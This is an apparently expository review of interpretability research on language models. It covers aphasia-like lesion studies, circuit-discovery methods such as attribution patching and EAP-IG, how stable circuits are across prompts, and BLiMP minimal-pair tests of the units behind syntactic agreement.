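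Part of this overlap comes from the way the search breaks ties. Removing a single head often changes nothing, and in Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be removed without changing a word of the Cinderella story. The search adds these tied heads to the lesion in layer order, whatever the target, so two searches that reach them will add the same ones. The pairs still share 383 heads when those that tied in both rankings are left out, compared with 156 expected by chance. The searches for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia therefore removed many of the same heads, and damage to these shared heads could harm answers to any prompt without producing the symptoms characteristic of either type.

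The general damage may come more from the size of the lesions than from which heads were removed. The largest lesion removed 578 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B, after which the model got none of the 15 short answers right. Losing more than half the heads would probably impair more than the Cinderella task. The researchers compared each damaged model with its intact version but not with a matched random lesion, so we can't tell whether the selected heads matter more for language than others.

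A large lesion found on one prompt will therefore probably harm a model's answers to other prompts too. The claim that it causes a particular kind of breakdown needs separate testing, on prompts that weren't used to choose the lesion. In the October 2026 study, the specific types of breakdown failed that test almost completely. Roll and colleagues' contrast did recur across their prompts, but it is a small average difference between two large groups of lesions, and it doesn't show that any single lesion causes the same symptoms on different prompts.

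## Do different prompts point to the same components?

In the search for aphasia-like lesions, each set of attention heads was chosen from a model's answer to one prompt, so it is unsurprising that the type of breakdown rarely recurred on other prompts. Studies of circuits usually choose components from hundreds of prompts. If the chosen components reflect how a model performs a task, another set of prompts for the same task should lead to the same components. Large components such as feed-forward blocks tend to recur across prompt sets, but they also recur across unrelated tasks. Neurons and connections between components recur less reliably, and rewording the prompts can change most of the connections selected.

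### Scoring components with a pair of prompts

The search for a circuit starts from two similar prompts with different answers. For subject-verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The book on the table", which should be followed by "is", and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table", which should be followed by "are". Activation patching replaces one component's activity in the clean run with its activity from the corrupted run and measures how far the preference for "is" drops. This takes a separate run for every component, which is slow for a thousand heads and blocks and impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

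Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

score = (corrupted activity − clean activity) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the preference for the right answer changes as the component's activity changes. Suppose a head's activity is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4. The score is (1 − 3) × 0.4 = −0.8, so patching this head should lower the preference by about 0.8. Real activity is a list of numbers, so the program multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. Scoring every component takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The circuit is the set of components with the largest scores, often averaged over many pairs of prompts.

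The estimate is poor if the gradient changes between the two activities. A component may have a gradient near zero at its clean activity but still have a large effect when its activity changes. A common variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), therefore averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. An edge is a connection between two components, but the method can also score whole components or neurons.

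Researchers compare two circuits A and B with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts they share by the number of parts that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten components each and share five, 15 components appear in at least one of them, so J is 5/15, or 0.33. J also depends on circuit size. Two random circuits would have a J of about 0.05 if each contained a tenth of the model's components, and 0.33 if each contained half.

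### New examples and new wordings

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of instability. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same source, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much a fixed circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour differs from one prompt to the next.

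Sample-wise variance is largely an artefact of the usual measure of a circuit's quality. To test a circuit, researchers hold everything outside it at its activity on the corrupted prompt. They then calculate

faithfulness = change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output

where each change is from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and 1 is a perfect score. If the full model's preference changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, faithfulness is 5, which looks terrible although the two differ by just 0.04. For one sentence, the distance from a perfect score was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme scores mostly came from sentences on which the full model's own preference barely changed.

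CEAP reduced resampling variance by using a better scoring rule than EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step between the two inputs the same weight, even at steps where a component's activity doesn't change. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activity changes during that step. Suppose the activity changes by 0, 0, 0 and 2 over four steps, with gradients of 5, 5, 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 8. CEAP gets 2, because the activity changes only in the last step, where the gradient is 1.

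Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts each and measuring the overlap between the resulting circuits. They tested two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, keeping the sentence templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Resampling may matter little for larger units, since in several model families *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlap indices of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits of whole components found with different random seeds.

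Rewording had a far larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts built from many templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. CEAP can't remove this difference, because it comes from the model's response to the templates and not from noise in the scores.

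Template design may explain part of the split. In six of the 15 pairs of templates, the noun that differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt is the last word, as in "The authors said the senator". In the other nine it comes earlier, as in "The author next to the senators", so attention has to carry the noun's number to the end of the prompt. A model could reasonably use different connections in the two cases. If this difference separates the groups, "subject-verb agreement" is too broad a name for what the prompts test, and the result doesn't show that every small change of wording leads to a new circuit.

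Wu and colleagues also tested whether circuits for different templates overlap more in sparse models, whose developers force most of the weights to zero during training. This kind of training is known to produce smaller circuits. The tasks came from computer code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between different tasks, and for the quotation-mark task the two increases were similar. A model with fewer weights available may have to use the same parts for everything, so the rise in overlap is not good evidence that the models had come to use one method across templates.

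### One circuit for each family of prompts

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result by a different method. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". They used 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, with 100 prompts for each wording and order, or 3,000 in all.

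Their method doesn't need a corrupted prompt. They start from the components that directly raise the probability of the right name. For each attention head among them, they remove signals from earlier components, largest first, until the head no longer attends strongly to the word in question. They then trace the sources of those signals in the same way, back to the first layers. This gives one circuit for each prompt the model answers correctly.

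None of the three models had a single circuit for the task, and the models differed in what separated their circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits differed mainly between the two orders of names. In Pythia-160M, which is of similar size and design, they differed mainly by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, neither name order nor wording had a clear effect, and circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits in general.

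Some heads, such as head 9 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, received almost the same signals with either order of names. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the answer to the end of the prompt, also appeared in both circuits, but its incoming signals differed so much that their cosine similarity was negative. When the answer is the second of the two names, as "Kelly" is above, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the copying head picks up this mark. When the answer comes first, the model relies on more general signs of sentence structure. These details are tentative, because a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical check. A lesion study could easily miss the difference in the copying head's signals, because removing the head might do the same harm with both orders.

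Franco and colleagues propose to describe each family of prompts separately, representing it by the circuit that is on average most similar to the others in that family. Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, or predict how changing a known circuit will affect an unfamiliar template, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one of their examples, a patch based on a circuit from another sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones.

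A list of representative circuits is useful only to the extent that we can tell which family a new prompt belongs to. The order of the names would be a good guide in GPT-2 small, but neither order nor wording is in Gemma 2 2B, so the list would help little in predicting the circuit for the next prompt there. Wu and colleagues note that current methods can group templates only after the templates have been analysed.

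### Does a circuit work on other prompts?

Two circuits can share few parts and do the same job, so overlap alone doesn't answer the question. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task remains faithful on another. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and used 600 prompts per variant to find each circuit. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

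Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The typical overlap between the circuits was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45 respectively, so overlap couldn't be used to tell two-way transfer from one-way transfer. Circuits could lose much of their faithfulness on another variant. In a task that lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer also varied by task, and circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in every pair.

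A circuit that works on all the prompts may combine two separate circuits. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and looked for a single circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. Averaging over many templates can therefore hide differences between them. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping examples by their pattern of scores, then looking for a circuit in each group.

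A faithful circuit may also fail to reproduce a model's mistakes, which are what a lesion study records. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested four circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside each circuit with its average activity. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on over 97% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong. Restoring some of the attention heads missing from a hand-built circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14 to 75%, with almost no loss on the correct answers. Components that seem irrelevant when the model answers correctly can thus determine its errors.

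The strongest evidence for stability under rewording comes from larger models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had five models of 7 to 27 billion weights rate texts on qualities such as grammar or similarity in meaning. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. The overlap fell noticeably only when they renamed the prompt's field labels.

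This contradicts the results for GPT-2 small less directly than it seems to. Paraphrasing an instruction leaves the text being judged unchanged, whereas the agreement templates change where the model has to find the answer. Model size could also contribute to the difference. Franco and colleagues and Rai and colleagues each tested small and larger models on the same rewordings, but their larger models came from different families than their small ones, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of family.

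### Components that recur for every task

Components that recur across the prompts for one task may be needed for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam. Their five models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B.

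For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. They measured consistency as reuse, the share of each example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activity to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the drop from zeroing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal calculated under modified rules.

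| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, circuits of heads and blocks were very consistent across examples, but removing the circuit for addition harmed addition barely more than removing the circuit for science questions did. Removing a neuron circuit mainly harmed the task it was found for, although few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

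Part of the first result follows from the size of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components. For addition, almost all of these were feed-forward blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, so reuse was almost certain to be high. Removing 24 of the 26 blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, so a specificity gap near zero was just as predictable. A random control with the same mix of components is also impossible, because only two blocks remain outside the circuit.

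Another of Li and Subramani's experiments is less open to this objection. They took pairs of tasks and removed only the components in one task's circuit but not the other's. For five of the six tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. So heads and blocks can be specific to a task, but appearing in only one of two circuits doesn't show that they are.

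Smaller circuits may give clearer results. Feldhus and colleagues looked for components that their models used for both ratings and yes/no judgements. In Qwen2.5-14B, they found two, both feed-forward blocks. Zeroing them destroyed the model's ability to rate texts, but accuracy fell only from 69 to 64% on physics questions and didn't change on one set of yes/no questions. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the shared set had ten components, and zeroing it lowered physics accuracy from 53 to 38%. Zeroing random sets of ten lowered it further, to 23%. Feldhus and colleagues take this difference as a sign of specificity, but random sets can include the earliest blocks, where damage tends to be worst. The two-block result is more persuasive because the model's knowledge survived almost intact.

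Neuron circuits had clear effects on most tasks, even though different prompts reused few of the same neurons. However, removing the circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this task in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which describe a layer's activity as a long list of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the prompts' shared template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

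### When two methods choose different components

The scoring method can change a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani found a Jaccard index of 0.23 between the circuits of heads and blocks found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task, but 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

The methods even differ on which kind of component matters. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit but only 19% of the RelP circuit. A researcher trying to disrupt the task might therefore lesion feed-forward blocks if using EAP-IG, but attention heads if using RelP. An index of 0.23 is well above the 0.05 expected from random circuits of this size, so both methods probably detect something real. Both are approximations, but this model has only 234 heads and blocks, so researchers could check the results by patching every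 component directly on a sample of prompts.

### What a recurring component can tell us

These studies seem to conflict mostly because they compare different things. Li and Subramani's addition problems all have the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =", so their high reuse figure shows that components recur when the numbers change, not when the wording does. Wu et al. and Franco et al. changed the sentence itself and compared finer units. Franco et al. found that families of prompts were harder to tell apart when they compared only heads and blocks, or only connections, than when they also compared the signals passing along the connections. The same head can take part in two different computations, which a list of heads doesn't show.

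Circuit size and averaging probably explain some of the remaining gap between the near-zero overlap in Wu and colleagues' study and the indices of around 0.5 in Rai and colleagues'. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections after averaging over 600 prompts, which favours connections used across many prompts. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An index from one study therefore can't serve as a benchmark for another unless the units, circuit sizes and scoring methods match.

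The size of the unit matters most for lesion studies. Roll and colleagues erased whole matrices, which are closer in size to the heads and blocks in Li and Subramani's study than to the neurons. So we should expect different prompts to point to many of the same matrices, and lesions to those matrices to disrupt many tasks at once. Finding the same matrix again with new prompts would show that the model depends on it, but not what the matrix does.

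In Llama 3.2-3B, for example, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which directed most of its attention to the marker that opens every text. Someone who had studied only addition would have found this head repeatedly and might well have called it an addition head.

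## What do minimal pairs reveal that free text does not?

Minimal pairs can show that a lesion disrupts a particular grammatical contrast, such as subject-verb agreement, because they limit what else can go wrong. This helps distinguish narrow damage from damage to a component the model needs for every task, which researchers will keep finding however they word their prompts. But researchers have mostly tested lesions on new sentences from the same template they used to choose which units to lesion, and the units that respond most reliably to a contrast aren't necessarily the ones the model depends on.

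### Scoring a pair

To score a pair, the researcher gives the model both sentences and adds up the log-probabilities that it assigns to each sentence's tokens:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

margin = log P(acceptable sentence) − log P(unacceptable sentence)

The model passes if the margin is above zero. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50%.

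In "The keys to the cabinet are/is on the table", the first five words add the same amount to both totals, so only the verb and the words after it can make the totals differ. The probabilities below are invented.

| Model | Verb | Probability of the verb | Probability of "on the table" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | are | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.0020 |
| Intact | is | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |
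| Lesioned | are | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Lesioned | is | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |

The intact model makes the acceptable sentence five times as probable as the other, a margin of log 5, or 1.61. After the lesion, the acceptable sentence is half as probable as the other, which makes the margin −0.69, and the model fails. The model would still pass after a milder lesion that cut the margin to 0.1, so accuracy misses any damage that doesn't reverse the preference.

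### A benchmark of 67,000 pairs

Most of this research uses an English collection that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) presented in *BLiMP*, short for the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It covers 67 grammatical phenomena in 12 categories, with 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon. These pairs come from four of the categories:

| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
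| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

A program made the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. To check them, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each phenomenon. The majority chose the sentence labelled acceptable in 96.4% of cases, and individuals did so in 88.6%.

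Minimal pairs remove two sources of doubt that come with free text, because no language model has to label the symptoms and no decoding method can create them. Scoring also takes little compute, so a researcher can use thousands of items, whereas Roll and colleagues used 20 prompts.

Minimal pairs also have a right answer, which other automatic measures may lack. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled the 1.1% of a model's neurons that it had identified as key to particular word classes. The model's predicted next word then changed class in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. But a change of class isn't necessarily an error, since a noun like "dog" and an adjective like "old" can both follow "the".

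### What the score leaves out

Because the researcher supplies both sentences, the test can't show how a damaged model writes. A model that falls into a loop whenever it generates text might still give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The test therefore can't detect repetition, the most common symptom in Roll and colleagues' study.

The templates also limit what a good score shows. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the program that generates the pairs sometimes produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but note that both members of a pair are then equally odd. That answers the complaint about meaning but not the one about variety, because a thousand pairs from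 one template are more like one prompt with different words filled in than a thousand separate prompts.

A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. BLiMP gives both sentences in a pair the same number of vocabulary entries, but a model may split those entries into different numbers of tokens. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) therefore used only pairs with the same number of tokens.

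Word frequency is a particular problem in lesion studies because damage can change how strongly it affects a model's predictions. When Roll and colleagues erased a gate matrix in Gemma 3-1B, the average log-probability per token of texts by people without aphasia rose from −11.27 to −8.54. They think the damaged model gave more of its probability to common words such as articles and forms of "to be". Such a model might prefer "is" to "are" after any subject. It would score 50% on a set of minimal pairs in which each verb is right half the time, but 0% on a set in which "are" is always right. Neither score would show that the lesion had damaged a component for agreement.

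A model without grammar can also score above or below 50%. Warstadt and colleagues tested a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. It scored 61.2% overall, but 79.5% on irregular verb forms and 36.9% on ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply). GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall. A lesion that left GPT-2 with only local word patterns might therefore lower its overall score by only about 20 points, and its scores in some categories by far less.

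### Choosing units on one half and testing on the other

The largest lesion study with minimal pairs is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights each. A unit in their study is one entry of the residual stream after one layer, not a feed-forward neuron. Gemma 3-4B, for example, has 34 layers with 2,560 entries per layer, so it has 87,040 units.

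For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they used a functional localiser:

1. Split the 1,000 pairs into two halves.
2. Run the sentences from one half through the model and record the size of each unit's activity, ignoring its sign, at the last token.
3. Calculate a t-statistic for each unit and select the top 1%.
4. Set the selected units to zero and measure accuracy on the other half.

The t-statistic compares a unit's activity on the acceptable and unacceptable sentences:

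t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

Here m is a unit's average activity for each kind of sentence, s² is the variance of that activity and n is the number of sentences. A unit scores highly if its activity differs between the two kinds by much more than it varies within each.

The selection was stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately on each half, the two sets shared 63 to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for two random sets. When they used only acceptable sentences and randomly labelled half of them "unacceptable", the overlap was 1.03%.

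The relabelling control rules out units that stand out regardless of the input. It doesn't show that the selected units respond to grammar, because any regular difference between the two kinds of sentence would also appear in both halves. If the unacceptable sentences in a set all contain "ever", a unit that responds to that word will be selected every time.

Removing the selected units reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, across all models and phenomena.

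| Lesion | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% of units set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

With 5% of units removed, random damage was nearly as harmful as selected damage, so a localiser is most informative when the lesion is small. The last row is a weaker check than it sounds because Kryvosheieva and colleagues set every selected unit to the average over all units and layers rather than to its own average. This had nearly the same effect as zeroing in five of the models, so the larger loss from random units probably comes from the other two, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

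The averages also hide large differences between models. With 1% of units removed, accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by 3.92 to 5.54 in GPT2-XL, Llama, Falcon and Phi, and by 0.76 in DeepSeek. Gemma and Mistral together account for 63% of the total loss. The same procedure thus found units that mattered far more in some models than in others of similar size.

### A reliable response is not a causal role

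Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation between how consistently units were selected, measured by the overlap of the two halves, and the change in accuracy after the lesion (R = 0.164, p = .184). If anything, lesioning the more consistent sets led to somewhat smaller losses. Selecting the same units again on new pairs therefore cannot replace lesioning them. A unit may register that a sentence is odd without affecting the probabilities, or other units may carry the same information.

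GPT-2 small has four attention heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested whether the model uses these heads to identify the subject. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", each with one ending that suits the subject ("blooming") and one that suits the other noun ("made"). They forced the four heads to attend only to the other noun.

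On their scale, 1 is the model's preference when "flower" is the only noun, and 0 is its preference when "bed" is the only noun. Redirecting the four heads lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated "flower" as the subject. Random sets of four heads had a larger effect than the chosen ones in 12% of simulations, and in 3.5% on a second measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words. The heads probably have some influence, but the model can identify the subject without them.

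The most responsive units can also be in different layers from those where damage hurts accuracy most. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, the units for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) disrupted selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, four layers at a time. Disrupting the early layers reduced BLiMP accuracy by far the most, and subject-verb agreement was one of the two worst-affected categories. The two studies used different models and kinds of unit, so their findings don't strictly conflict. Early damage also disturbs everything computed later, whereas activity at the last token shows where the model's responses to the two sentences differ strongly by that point.

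*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* scores every neuron in Qwen3 by how reliably its activity separates the two members of a minimal pair. The scores peak in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in middle to late layers for conceptual knowledge. Because they are based on activity alone, the scores are useful for choosing what to lesion but can't replace the lesions.

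The type of unit matters too. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), zeroing selected attention and feed-forward neurons together lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 3%, while zeroing random ones lowered it by less than 1%. Zeroing selected entries of the hidden state did no more harm than zeroing random entries. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a difference for such entries, so their result may depend on the models or on how the entries were selected.

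### Which sentence changed?

Accuracy can also hide how a lesion affects a pair. The margin between the two sentences may shrink because the acceptable one becomes less probable, the unacceptable one becomes more probable, or both change by different amounts. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked at each sentence separately.

They looked for "violation detectors", parts of a model that become active when a sentence breaks a rule and lower that sentence's probability. Their candidates were the sparse autoencoder features that were more active on BLiMP's unacceptable sentences than on its acceptable ones. Removing a true detector should make unacceptable sentences more probable without changing the probability of acceptable ones.

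In GPT-2 small, removing 15 such features raised the log-probability of sentences with agreement errors by 0.263 and of correct sentences by 0.229, so the margin between them shrank by only 0.034. Removing random features lowered both log-probabilities by about 0.02. The selected features had a clear effect, but little of it was specific to agreement. Across six models from the GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen families, only one category in one model, GPT-2, passed all of Hardy and Padó's tests for a detector.

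These results don't rule out detectors spread over several layers, because the experiments removed features from one layer at a time. But they show why a lesion study should report the log-probabilities of both the correct and the incorrect sentence in each pair. Two lesions can reduce accuracy by the same amount, one by making correct sentences less probable and the other by making incorrect sentences more probable.

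### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' main claim concerns the overlap between phenomena. Of the units selected for one kind of agreement, a sizeable share were also selected for others:

| Category | Same category | Other kinds of agreement | All other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement ("that chair") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
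| Anaphor agreement | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

They conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, and that the models have no general-purpose syntax units. No unit appeared in the sets for all 67 phenomena. Within the quantifier and irregular-form categories, phenomena shared almost no units, although each phenomenon's own set was stable. They also found that languages with more similar syntax shared more agreement units in Gemma (rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 language pairs).

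One of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' controls weakens the claim that the shared units respond to syntax. They replaced nouns or verbs in acceptable sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. They then selected the units that separated the original sentences from the altered ones. These lexical units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. That is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, as they point out, but higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of syntax, so many of the shared units may respond to a change of word rather than to a broken rule.

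Lesions could help to settle whether different kinds of agreement share units. If they do, removing the units selected for "that chair" should also harm performance on "the keys are", and should harm unrelated phenomena less. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each lesion only on the phenomenon they had used to choose it, so their accuracy figures don't show whether any of the damage was specific to agreement.

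### Small checks in Qwen

Roll and colleagues used minimal pairs in two small checks on larger models, and they class both checks as exploratory. In Qwen2.5-3B, they damaged the key, gate and up matrices at 75% severity in layers 7, 18 and 28, and tested the model on 70 items covering syntax and meaning. The gate lesion in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30.0 points on meaning. Key and up lesions left accuracy near baseline.

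The percentages imply the number of items. A loss of 52.5 points is a whole number of items only if there were 40 syntax items, so the model lost 21 of them. The other 30 items tested meaning, and the model lost nine of those.

Averaged over the three layers, gate lesions lowered scores by 17.5 points on syntax and 10.0 on meaning. These drops are exactly a third of those at layer 7, so the other two layers had no net effect. The whole effect comes from layer 7, an early layer, although the averages alone would suggest a moderate weakness throughout the model. This fits the harm from early damage in Llama 3.1 8B.

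The result is less helpful for distinguishing attention damage from feed-forward damage, because the up matrix is also a feed-forward component and damaging it did almost nothing. The check only separates the gate from the other two matrices.

It also doesn't show that the gate matters more for syntax than for meaning. Accuracy on syntax can't have started above 100%, so it ended at 47.5% or less, which is no better than guessing. If accuracy on meaning fell from 80% to 50%, it also reached chance, and the drop was smaller only because accuracy started lower.

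The second check, on Qwen2.5-7B, used 20 items and lesions in a middle layer. None of the three matrices caused a drop when lesioned, but 20 items are too few to detect a modest loss. The result also can't show that the larger model is more robust, because lesions halfway through the smaller model had no net effect either. A fair comparison would have to include an early layer.

### A circuit for living things

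Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, adapted minimal pairs to test a distinction in meaning. Both sentences in a pair are acceptable, but they call for different endings. "The victim was examined by the" should lead to a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" to a thing or an event. For each opening, they compared the model's average score for over 400 nouns for people with its average for over 400 other nouns. The model passed only if it scored the nouns for people higher after the first opening and the other nouns higher after the second.

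Requiring a model to pass both halves of a pair lowers chance to 25%. It also prevents a model from passing through a fixed preference, because one that always favours people passes only half of each pair. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3-4B passed 45 to 50% of 9,532 pairs. Punzo and colleagues looked for circuits using only the pairs that each model had passed, so the circuits describe its successes and not its errors.

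The circuits contained between 1.7% and 13% of each model's connections, and repeating the search on different samples produced nearly the same circuits. Disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections almost eliminated the preference in all four models (faithfulness fell below 0.1), while disabling 20 random connections had no comparable effect. This is stronger evidence that a small part of a model is necessary for a task than a loss of a few points on BLiMP.

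The circuits were less reliable on other material. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentence openings from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some", and also replaced the common nouns with names. The table shows the accuracy of each circuit on its own, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | BLiMP openings, common nouns | Original openings, names | BLiMP openings, names |
|---|---|---|---|
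| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3-4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

Most circuits worked under one change, but none worked under both. Even the good results on BLiMP openings are ambiguous, because these openings have no counterpart that calls for a thing, so a circuit that always favoured people would also do well. That might be why two circuits scored higher than the full models they came from. Punzo and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient on the new material, but not whether disabling the 20 connections would still impair performance there.

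### Building a better test

A good set of pairs needs several templates for each contrast, because overlap between the units selected on two halves of one template is weak evidence that other sentences would select the same units. For subject-verb agreement, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units selected on BLiMP overlapped with those selected on three other collections by 18.3, 9.8 and 6.1%. For questions and similar sentences with a displaced phrase, the overlap was 5.0%. All of these are above the 1% expected by chance, but far below the 63 to 95% within a template. Researchers could test directly whether the damage carries over by selecting units on some templates and measuring the effect of lesioning them on others.

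The test items also need new words. Punzo and colleagues built their pairs by combining every noun in a group with every pair of verbs, so the pairs they held back shared many words with the pairs they used in their search. They suggest splitting the data by vocabulary or by type of event.

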